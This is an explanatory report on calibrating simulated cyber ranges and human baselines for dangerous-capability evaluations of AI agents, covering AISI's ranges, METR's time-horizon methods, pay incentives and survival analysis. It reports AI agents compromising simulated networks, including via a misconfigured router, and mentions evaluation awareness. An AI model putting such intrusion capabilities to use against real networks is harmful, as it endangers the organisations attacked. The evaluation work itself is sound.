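# Calibrating the realism of simulated AI test environments with human professionals and expert review

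## Simulated test environments and what it means for one to be realistic

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI system could do something that would cause serious harm in the real world, such as breaking into a company's network. The system is usually an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Evaluators can't let an agent attack a real hospital's network to find out whether it would succeed, so they observe it in a sandbox, which is a closed, simulated computing environment.

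The more closely a sandbox resembles the real world, the more evaluators can learn from its results about what would happen there. Evaluators have two main ways to check the resemblance. They can time practitioners, people who do the simulated kind of work for a living, in the same sandbox, and they can ask experts to judge how realistic it is. Most of the evidence from both methods comes from cybersecurity and software, and some of it may not carry over to other fields.

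### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The agent starts with limited access inside the network and must gain control of all of it. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them.

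Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, as AISI reported in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model averaged 16 steps.

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a sandbox that simulates a whole network of machines. Evaluators also use a smaller and older kind of test, the capture-the-flag task, in which an agent connects to a vulnerable server and earns points if it retrieves a secret string (the flag) stored there (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). A program can grade this by comparing two strings. A range takes much more work to build. Ghanem wants it to have several operating systems, firewalls between its parts, monitoring tools and false leads. He also wants the clues spread out, so that a document on one machine might reveal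 the layout of another part of the network. The agent then has to explore, back out of dead ends and reuse what it learned in one part of the network in another.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, has no route planted by its designers for the attacker to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on Zero Energy and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

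### Four things that people call realism

Zero Energy is clearly more realistic than The Last Ones in one sense, but "realistic" can refer to at least four different properties, and a sandbox can have any of them without the others.

One is the technical match, meaning how closely the machines, software and layout resemble real systems. Zero Energy matches them in many ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that looks for malicious activity). But the network is small and has no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that real companies accumulate. AISI noted that few organisations today run everything on their own premises. It also had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature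 that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, so simulation technology itself puts some limit on the technical match. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI also ran every test with the internet off, whereas a real intruder would have internet access.

A simulation can demand the same work as the real task without resembling it. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* cites an example from medical training, where teachers use chicken breasts to train people to reach a blood vessel with the help of ultrasound. A chicken breast looks nothing like a patient, but the trainee practises the right skill on it. The reverse can happen in a cyber range. If a designer copied every machine of a real company and then told the agent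 which one to attack and how, the copy would be technically perfect, but it would leave out the searching that takes up much of a real intrusion. Ghanem sees a milder version of this in ranges built for teaching, which often leave the player few options because the exercise is meant to demonstrate one particular weakness.

Realism also depends on whether actions have consequences and whether anyone opposes the attacker. A real intruder who makes too much noise may be noticed and lose access. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated endpoint protection, but no human or AI responds to an attack in progress. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) isolates the effect of opposition on the attacker's success by running an attacking agent on the same infrastructure with and without AI defenders. Results from *AgentCyberRange*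 (2026), an open set of ranges for testing agents, suggest that opposition matters a good deal. Under defensive pressure, the agents triggered honeypots, which are decoys set out to catch intruders, and left warning signals.

The last kind of realism is apparent realism, or how real the environment looks to whoever is inside it. Medical educators call this psychological fidelity, which *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation* describes as the degree to which a trainee perceives the simulation as real or accepts it as such. Apparent realism can differ from the technical match. Some studies reviewed in *From Realism to Learner Engagement* suggest that simulations can provoke emotional and bodily reactions like those of real clinical work even when their physical realism is limited. A practitioner knows that a sandbox is a test because somebody recruited them for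 it, but an agent may not have been told. Whether the agent can tell anyway (its evaluation awareness) is a separate question from all the kinds of realism described above.

Researchers who study training simulators have made similar distinctions since the 1970s. *The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education* divides fidelity into physical, functional, behavioural and perceptual dimensions. These map fairly well onto the technical match, the work and the appearance. None of them clearly covers opposition, presumably because nobody on a simulated ship's bridge is working against the trainee.

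A range's realism can therefore be judged only against its purpose. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* makes this point about virtual reality, where a golf-swing simulator has to draw out realistic movements but a simulator for a purely mental skill may not need realistic ergonomics. When Ghanem described AISI's ranges, the attacker started with access to the network already. Such a range can test whether an agent can spread through a network from a foothold, but not whether it could trick an employee into giving it that foothold.

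### Difficulty is a separate scale

Difficulty and realism often increase together, as they did from The Last Ones to Zero Energy, but a test can be harder without being more realistic.

AISI grades its short cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them, and the top grade corresponds to more than ten years in the field. No model could complete a task of that grade before April 2025. Yet even these tasks each test a particular skill in isolation, whereas a real attack requires chaining steps across machines. Ghanem adds that much of what matters for real-world risk is too boring to put in a puzzle that people play for fun. He suspects that the most informative differences between people and models are in those boring parts.

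Real systems can be easy to attack. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals attack a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and asked each to work for at least ten hours. All ten found at least one critical vulnerability that gave system or administrator-level access. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped after less than 20 minutes but still had four valid findings. Some of the network's vulnerabilities were easy to find, even though no simulation is technically more realistic than a network in use.

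A test can also keep realism roughly constant and vary difficulty. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, sets tasks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and grades them by difficulty. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 63% of the Easy tasks and 30% of the Medium ones.

### People and agents, in the sandbox and in real work

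A sandbox result is useful only if it supports a conclusion about something that evaluators mostly cannot watch. Four situations are in play:

| | In the sandbox | In real work |
|---|---|---|
| People | Evaluators recruit practitioners and time them | Practitioners already do this work, and evaluators can time it or consult records |
| Agents | Evaluators can run as many attempts as they can pay for | Evaluators rarely see this, and it is what they want to know |

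Companies hire practitioners to attack their networks with permission, known as penetration testing, so the upper right cell can be filled. The lower right cell is nearly empty because a careless scan of a live network can knock out services that people depend on. When Lin and colleagues ran agents on the university's network, a researcher watched the agents the whole time and could stop them, while a member of the IT department watched the logs. AISI has also tried models on its own working cloud systems, where they helped to find misconfigurations. AISI reports that the methods relying more on human effort gave more conclusive results, so the exercise is weak evidence about what an agent does alone.

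The inference from the three observable cells to the fourth is easier to examine as a ratio. The notation here is this text's own. Let T(sandbox) be the time that practitioners need for a task in the sandbox and T(real) the time that they need for the corresponding real job. Then

r(human) = T(real) / T(sandbox)

The ratio r(human) is the time people take on the real job divided by the time they take in the sandbox. A value of 1 means the two times are equal. A value of 3 means the real job takes three times as long, perhaps because the sandbox leaves out the false leads, the waiting and the need to keep quiet. The same ratio for the agent is r(agent), so the agent's real time is its sandbox time multiplied by r(agent). Nobody knows r(agent), since finding it would require watching the agent do real work, so the evaluator uses r(human) instead. The predicted time is therefore off by a factor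 of r(human) / r(agent).

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Practitioners take 20 hours in a range and 60 hours on a comparable real network, so r(human) is 3. An agent finishes the range in 10 hours, and the evaluator predicts 30 hours for the real network. If r(agent) is actually 9, the agent needs 90 hours and the evaluator has overrated it. If r(agent) is 1, the agent needs 10 hours and the evaluator has underrated it. The 20 and the 60 were right in both cases. Calibration with people helps to predict agents only so far as r(agent) is close to r(human), and careful timing of people does nothing to make it so. (An agent that never finishes has no completion time, but the same problem arises with success rates or with steps completed.)

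There are reasons to expect a gap between r(agent) and r(human) in either direction. AISI notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. Lin and colleagues found that agents had trouble with graphical interfaces. If a sandbox offers only a command line and the real job involves clicking through an administrator's web page, the difference delays people only briefly, but an agent may get stuck, which pushes r(agent) above r(human). A larger network has the opposite effect. ARTEMIS, the strongest agent set-up in the study, could run up to eight sub-agents at once, and a network of thousands of machines adds less time for a system like that than for one person.

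A given model may not have a single r(agent). Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. On Cybench, a standard collection of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in a simpler scaffold, CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, the ARTEMIS version scored 53.2 points, ahead of half the professionals, and the CyAgent version scored 19.4, behind all of them. An evaluator who had seen only the Cybench scores would have had no reason to expect this gap. ARTEMIS probably did better partly because it ran for the full ten hours that counted, while CyAgent stopped after just under two. Running longer helps an agent little on short puzzles. These are single runs on one network, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

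### Errors in both directions

Results from these tests bear on real decisions. According to Constantin, AISI said that the Zero Energy runs support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A sandbox that is easier than the real world makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and may lead a developer or government to restrict a model that could not do the same damage outside the test.

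An environment that is too artificial, or broken, can also hide a danger. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. A month later AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version was stronger in general, so its success doesn't prove that the earlier one had the industrial skills. Limits on resources can hide ability too. AISI caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over the years, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the newest models can do.

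Zero Energy may be easier to attack than some real networks and harder than others. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the start easier than AISI intended. The rest was easier too, because there was no security team. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK agency that reviewed the range's design, therefore said that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports, that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The test result may therefore overstate the risk to a company with a capable security team and understate it for one with unpatched servers that nobody watches.

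## Choosing practitioners and giving them the same conditions as the agent

How long a person takes to complete a task depends on who attempts it, what they may use and how the evaluator pays them. A human baseline consists of the recorded results of people attempting the same task as the agent under stated conditions, so the evaluator has to settle all three before timing anyone.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, timed people on three collections of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of open-ended research problems in machine learning. SWAA (software atomic actions) consists of single steps, such as picking which of four files probably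 contains a password. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to calculate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

| | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used | 97, from 1 minute to 30 hours | 7, about 8 hours each | 66, from 1 to 30 seconds |
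| Participants | Outside contractors | The same pool of contractors | METR's own staff |
| Their goal | Reach a target score, and quickly | Get the best score they can in 8 hours | Choose or type the answer |
| What METR takes from the attempts | The times of successful attempts | The scores of people who worked 7 to 9 hours | The time from seeing the question to answering |

### Choosing the people

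An evaluator first decides which people the baseline should represent. METR chose professionals who know the field but have never seen the specific task. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, compares them to a skilled software engineer in the first day or week of a job. Someone who already knew the code would often be much faster. METR's professionals averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

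The meaning of an agent's result depends on which people it is compared with. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) relied heavily on "first blood" times, which record how long the first team in a hacking competition took to solve a puzzle. A typical expert would take longer, and Peters accepts that this could be a significant reason why his time horizons were so much lower than METR's horizons for software. Suppose that a puzzle takes a typical professional four hours and the fastest team one hour. An agent that solves half of such puzzles has a horizon of four hours when measured against typical professionals and one hour when measured against the fastest teams.

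Both scales are valid, but they answer different questions. An evaluator who is worried that AI will turn amateurs into attackers needs amateur participants. AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to study attackers below expert level, so for *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 participants and grouped them into skill tiers that included novices. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent* is a recruitment notice addressed to expert hackers, because the Stanford study it advertises is about peak human performance.

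The evaluator then has to check that recruits belong to the chosen population and can do the tasks they are given. Experience and degrees are easy to verify but only weakly predict whether a person can do a particular task. Kwa and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the human failures seemed to have causes that do not apply to models, including a lack of the right expertise. If a web-security specialist fails at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), the evaluator learns little about how hard the task is.

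Matching people to tasks reduces this problem. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a call for participants in a 2026 study modelled on METR's, offered tasks suited to each person's skills, from cryptography to attacks on compiled programs. It asked for at least 6 to 12 hours of work and offered 30 or more to people whose skills were a strong match. But if a different specialist attempts each task, the baseline represents a well-staffed team, while the agent attempts everything alone. This matters more for a cyber range, where one intruder may need several specialisms in a row, than for isolated puzzles.

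Skilled people are also scarce. Ten security professionals took part in the Lyptus study, which drew on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Even if each person worked 30 hours, that would allow only about an hour per task, so it is unlikely that several people timed every task, and individual differences probably affect the results considerably.

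Human attempts can also reveal faults in the tasks. METR had somebody complete every task at least once, which confirmed that the instructions were sufficient. Many of these trial runs were done by staff or under looser conditions, so METR left them out of the baseline figures. A question meant to take ten seconds is probably faulty if two competent people can't answer it. METR wrote 71 draft SWAA tasks and dropped those that more than one participant failed, which left 66.

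### Giving people and agents the same conditions

In software, a person and an agent can type commands into the same machine, so an evaluator can match their conditions very closely. Laboratory tasks have no such shared interface, because the agent can't physically handle equipment. UK AISI's *Human Agent* describes a mode of Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, in which a person works with the same task data, sandbox and scoring program as the model. The person logs in, reads the task and submits an answer with a typed command. Other commands let them pause the clock, leave a note or give up. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* describes similar commands in METR's own platform, Vivaria, which create a task environment with no agent in it. METR hires experts to work inside such environments.

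Sharing a sandbox gives the person the same machine and files as the agent, but not necessarily the same instructions. Many evaluations keep part of the instructions in the software that prompts the model, where a human participant never sees them. Intercode CTF, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, needed changes before people could attempt it in Inspect, because the task text didn't include everything they needed to know. An agent's software may also contain general advice on how to work. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) notes that these two coding agents come with elaborate prompts, which include an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks. A professional presumably doesn't need that advice, so an evaluator could reasonably leave it out of the person's briefing and report the difference.

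Participants can easily end up with internet access that the agent lacks. In Inspect, a participant who needs the web can use an ordinary browser outside the sandbox. If the agent is offline, as AISI's agents were in Zero Energy, this gives the participant an advantage that the sandbox can't prevent. Inspect's standard recording covers only the terminal, so a reviewer wouldn't see what the participant looked up.

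Scoring and the number of attempts also have to match, because a human or an agent that can test guesses will behave differently from one that gets a single chance. Inspect can let participants check a possible answer while they work, though this is off by default. Meridian Labs' *Claude Code*, the manual for an add-on that runs Anthropic's coding agent inside Inspect, describes a setting that gives the agent several scored attempts.

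Repeated runs are harder to match with people. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, starting fresh each time. A person who attempts a task again remembers the first attempt, so the evaluator would need eight people to match eight agent runs, and those people differ from each other in ways that runs of one model do not. Human baselines therefore mix variation between people with variation between attempts, and most studies have too few attempts per task to separate the two.

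A person's time limit has no exact equivalent for agents, which evaluators usually limit by tokens. METR added messages showing the agent how many tokens it has left, much as a person can look at a clock, but this doesn't make the two limits equal. Raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours in the Lyptus study, as The Decoder reports. Human time limits can be just as artificial. The professionals whom Lin and colleagues tested on a live network had about ten hours of work over four days of access, whereas most penetration tests last one to two weeks.

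### When identical conditions are unfair

A comparison between a person and an agent can be misleading even when their conditions are identical. Both may read the same text and type into the same terminal, alone and without outside help, but these conditions suit the agent.

Professionals working under the agent's conditions can lose the tools and colleagues they normally rely on. Participants can solve every task in METR's HCAST, for example, by editing text through a command line, and most tasks need no visual work, partly because current models are better at text. A professional who normally works in a graphical program has to do without it. Inspect helps a little by letting participants connect their preferred editor, but a penetration tester would still lack the scripts and notes they have built up over the years. None of METR's tasks involves working with or against anyone else, so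 participants also can't ask a colleague a question that could save them an hour.

METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how participants spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the sample, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding (sending network traffic through one machine to another). An agent reads the instructions in seconds and may well know the port-forwarding command without looking it up. On short tasks, much of the measured human time therefore has little to do with the difficulty of the task.

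METR used a different set-up for SWAA because its usual one adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. It built a separate web page on which the clock starts after the participant has read the general instructions and stops when they pick an answer. This is less like the agent's conditions but measures the time better.

Whether to match the conditions exactly depends on the comparison the evaluator wants. To compare people with agents in the sandbox, the evaluator should give people what the agent has, with allowances for the overhead just described. To measure r(human), the ratio of people's time on the real job to their time in the sandbox, the evaluator should give people the same tools in both places. If a tester uses their own software at work but not in the sandbox, the sandbox time goes up, r(human) falls, and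 the evaluator will conclude that the sandbox is closer to real work than it is. One set of attempts can't always serve both purposes. An evaluator with enough money could run some participants under the agent's conditions and others with their usual equipment, and the difference between the groups would show how much the restrictions hinder people.

### Time limits, pay and bonuses

METR paid HCAST participants bonuses for completing a task and for finishing it faster than other participants. The bonuses were clearly meant to stop people from dawdling, but Kwa and colleagues report that they also encouraged contractors to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to a task on which they expected to earn more. About 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes, and the success rate on longer tasks was often below half.

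The effect may be large. Kwa and colleagues calculated the participants' own time horizon in the same way as for a model and got about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, since many of the failures seemed to result from the payment scheme. Some participants stopped trying because stopping paid better, which matters for any claim that models have "overtaken" the human horizon.

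Hourly pay creates the opposite temptation, to work slowly. METR used it in a separate experiment in which 16 experienced developers did tasks from their own software projects, with and without AI. Becker says METR paid by the hour to resemble ordinary employment. He acknowledges that this might have weakened the incentive to finish quickly, but nothing he saw in the recordings persuaded him that it had. Trinity offers a flat $2,000 for about ten hours. A flat fee doesn't reward working slowly, but unless the study sets a minimum, a participant who gives up after six hours earns just as much.

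No pay scheme is neutral. Hourly pay seems the safest choice for comparing sandbox times with real work, because most people do the real work for a salary or a day rate, so any slackness will affect both sets of times. Bonuses make more sense when the evaluator wants to know how fast a motivated person could work, since a real attacker is presumably motivated.

RE-Bench largely avoids the problem of participants giving up. METR set no target score and told participants to get the best result they could in eight hours, which a program then scored on a continuous scale. In one task, they wrote code for a graphics processor, and the score depended on how fast it ran. In another, they trained a small language model to be a chatbot, and the score was how often its answers beat those of other models. Even a weak attempt at such a task yields a usable score, so participants have less reason to quit.

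RE-Bench gave participants eight hours per task and measured their scores, so it doesn't show how long each task takes to complete. Kwa and colleagues therefore rated every task at eight hours, and counted an agent as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked between seven and nine hours. This design also needs tasks on which partial progress is meaningful, so it doesn't suit a capture-the-flag task, where the player either has the flag or doesn't. A cyber range might work quite well. An evaluator could give practitioners eight hours in The Last Ones and count how many of its 32 steps they complete, as AISI does for agents.

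### Recording the session and asking people about it

METR recorded the screen and sound of HCAST attempts, and reviewers used the recordings to look for cheating. METR also needed the recordings to find out how much time went into reading instructions, a use that an evaluator may not foresee.

A debrief (an interview or questionnaire after the attempt) can supply reasons that a recording lacks. In the debrief for *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which the agent has to build another AI system for a simulated client, participants most often blamed their errors on going ahead with an unchecked assumption or partial information. Several said the attempt was hard because they had no labelled examples to test their work on, not because the client withheld information. If a real client would have supplied examples, their absence is a flaw in the simulation that timing the participants would not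 have revealed.

Debriefs are a poor source of task durations, though. After METR's experiment, the 16 developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but Becker reports that their tasks had taken 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. An evaluator should take durations from the recording and use the debrief to learn why a step took so long, whether the participant had seen a similar task before and what they would have done differently at work.

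### Practitioners who normally work with AI

METR did not allow AI tools in the HCAST attempts and discarded attempts in which participants had used them. It allowed them in RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. Deciding whether to allow AI tools has become much harder since then, because many practitioners no longer work without them.

METR (2026) had this problem when it repeated its experiment on developers' productivity. The new version began in August 2025 and involved 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. For each task a developer submitted, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of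 the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

The results moved towards a benefit from AI. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time. METR regards these results as very weak evidence, since the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were most likely to be missing from the study.

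A sandbox baseline partly avoids this problem because the evaluator assigns the tasks and participants can't hold any back, but people can still decline to take part. Those who remain may be people who never relied much on AI or who need the money, and it's hard to say whether they are faster or slower than their peers. Practitioners who are out of practice at working without AI could also take longer than they would have two years earlier. Tasks would then appear longer, and a model's time horizon would rise even if the model hadn't improved. METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that more people comply.

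The alternative is to let participants use AI. In January 2026, Meridian Labs added a "centaur mode" to its Inspect tools that gives the human participant Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex inside the sandbox (Meridian Labs, 2026). This is closer to how people now work, but it measures the person and the AI together. If the participant hands the whole task to Claude Code and waits, the human baseline mostly measures Claude Code, and comparing a similar agent with it would be circular.

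AI-assisted baselines also go out of date quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which novices and technical users had eight hours and help from chatbots based on the best models of August 2025, but still found the harder capture-the-flag tasks very difficult. RAND says that users without cyber expertise can now solve all of those tasks with newer agents. The time an unaided person needs doesn't change with every model release, so it is the better measure for tracking progress over several years.

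Aguirre and colleagues gave half of their 157 participants access to AI and put the other half in control groups without it, so that they could measure the effect of AI. On the easiest of three attack sequences, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates for completing a whole sequence were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder sequences with or without AI. The model's refusals were also an artificial obstacle, since criminals might have used a model with fewer restrictions. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

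Mixing AI-assisted and unaided times would distort the ratio r(human). Suppose, with invented numbers, that practitioners need 20 hours in a sandbox without AI, and that the comparable real job would take them 60 hours without AI but takes 30 with the AI tools they now use. Dividing 30 by 20 gives 1.5, but the like-for-like ratio is 3, so the evaluator would think the sandbox is twice as close to real work as it is. Company records of recent jobs will mostly contain assisted times, so an evaluator who uses company records needs either sandbox times from practitioners using AI tools or records from before these tools were common.

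### Reporting the baseline

Readers can't judge a human baseline without details that are easy to leave out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but its rules on human baselines apply equally well to cybersecurity. Under the standard, a developer reports how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible, and describe how it obtained any expert judgements it used instead.

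AISI's account of its cyber time horizons meets some of these requirements. AISI says it timed experts on over a third of its short cyber tasks and used estimates for the rest, and that it has only a few human attempts at the six longest tasks. It warns that other experts might have been faster or slower. But it doesn't say in this account how many experts took part, what their qualifications were, or whether they could use AI. A reader therefore can't tell whether the 16-minute horizon AISI gives for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is based on a specialist's speed or a generalist's.

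Kwa and colleagues give two success rates for the people who attempted their tasks. In the appendix, they count 286 successes in about 460 HCAST attempts, or 62%. In the main text, they count the same 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench combined, or 51%. The 62% figure is the better estimate of how often people succeeded on HCAST, because the 51% figure includes attempts at tasks that nobody could fail in the usual sense.

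## Turning human attempts into completion times

When several people attempt the same task, their times differ and some of them usually fail. The evaluator needs one completion time per task to compare people with agents and to calculate the ratio r(human). That figure can change by a factor of two depending on how the evaluator averages the times and treats the failures.

### Averaging the successful attempts

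METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 hours and the geometric mean is 2 hours, which is twice the faster time and half the slower one. The geometric mean suits completion times because people tend to differ by ratios, and because one very slow person affects it less than the arithmetic mean.

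METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author of the original time-horizon paper, estimates that METR's task times would be about 25% longer with the arithmetic mean. Both averages are valid. A manager budgeting hours for fifty similar jobs should use the arithmetic mean. An evaluator comparing times from two studies has to check that both used the same average.

A single attempt is a poor guide to how long a task usually takes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) treats each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimates the size of that factor from tasks several people finished. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, so a task that one person finished in 2 hours could easily have a true length of 40 minutes or 6 hours. More attempts improve the estimate, but slowly.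 With the spread METR estimated, the geometric mean of three attempts would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length in 80% of cases.

### People who did not finish

An attempt is censored if it ended by time limit or surrender, so that the evaluator knows only a lower bound on the completion time. Suppose that five people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Three finish in 2, 3 and 4 hours and two run out of time. The evaluator can ignore the two failures or enter them at 8 hours:

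Successes only: (2 × 3 × 4)^(1/3) ≈ 2.9 hours

Failures entered at 8 hours: (2 × 3 × 4 × 8 × 8)^(1/5) ≈ 4.3 hours

The second figure is a lower bound on the geometric mean that the five would have had with unlimited time, since the last two needed more than eight hours each. Survival analysis can estimate the mean itself. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the best fit to these five attempts gives a typical time of about 5.4 hours, nearly twice the success-only figure. With so few people, that estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve.

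Attempts that people abandon are harder to handle than attempts cut off by a time limit. If one of the two had quit after an hour, entering that attempt at 1 hour would lower the lower bound to 2.9 hours, no better than ignoring the failures. Standard survival analysis doesn't solve this, because it assumes that people who quit would have needed about as long as those who carried on, when they were probably the furthest from a solution.

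METR leaves all failed attempts out of its completion times. It acknowledges that survival analysis would give longer times, but says that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* mentions interruptions and boredom. If the two people who ran out of time in the example had never worked in the relevant field, 2.9 hours may well be the fairer figure. An evaluator with recordings of the sessions could review each failure, counting it as a censored attempt if the person was stuck on the task itself and dropping it otherwise.

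Counting only successes distorts time estimates more for long tasks than for short ones, because more people fail at long tasks. With an eight-hour limit and METR's estimate of the spread, a task that typically takes 2 hours would get a success-only time of about 1.9 hours, a 4-hour task about 3.1 hours and an 8-hour task about 4.3 hours. The success-only mean can never exceed the limit, however long the task takes. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* makes the same complaint, saying that most participants effectively had to stop at eight hours, so the times are probably too low, especially for the harder tasks.

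### The time-horizon formula

Once every task has a human time, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b(log h - log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. With b = 1 and a 50% horizon of 4 hours, the model should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 1 hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b slightly below 1.

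Peters traces the formula to exam design, where it relates a student's ability to the difficulty of a question. METR's innovation was to measure difficulty by human time. This treats two tasks that take humans equally long as equally hard for an agent, which they often aren't. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

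Some errors in the human times have little effect on the trend. If every recorded time t is too long by the same factor c, the curve fits equally well when the horizon h is also multiplied by c, because log(ch) - log(ct) = log h - log t. Every model's horizon is then too long by the factor c, but the doubling time (how long the horizon takes to double) stays the same. For example, if the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 4 hours in a year, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months. If all the human times should have been half as long, the horizon rose from 30 minutes to 2 hours, which is still two doublings.

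An error that grows with task length changes both the length of task that models appear able to complete and the time that length appears to take to double. Suppose models go from completing one-hour tasks to completing four-hour tasks in a year, a doubling time of six months. If the data list the one-hour tasks correctly but the four-hour tasks as eight-hour tasks, the models seem to go from one hour to eight hours in that year. That is three doublings, so the doubling time appears to be four months.

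Random errors in task times can also bias the horizon upward. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include several that only look long because the people attempting them were slow or someone's estimate was too high. METR estimates that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of zero to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours, a cruder correction, lowers recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

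The shape of the curve affects the horizon estimate even if the human times are perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, which makes the curve slope more gently and extend further into the long tasks. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

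### Timed attempts, estimates and first solves

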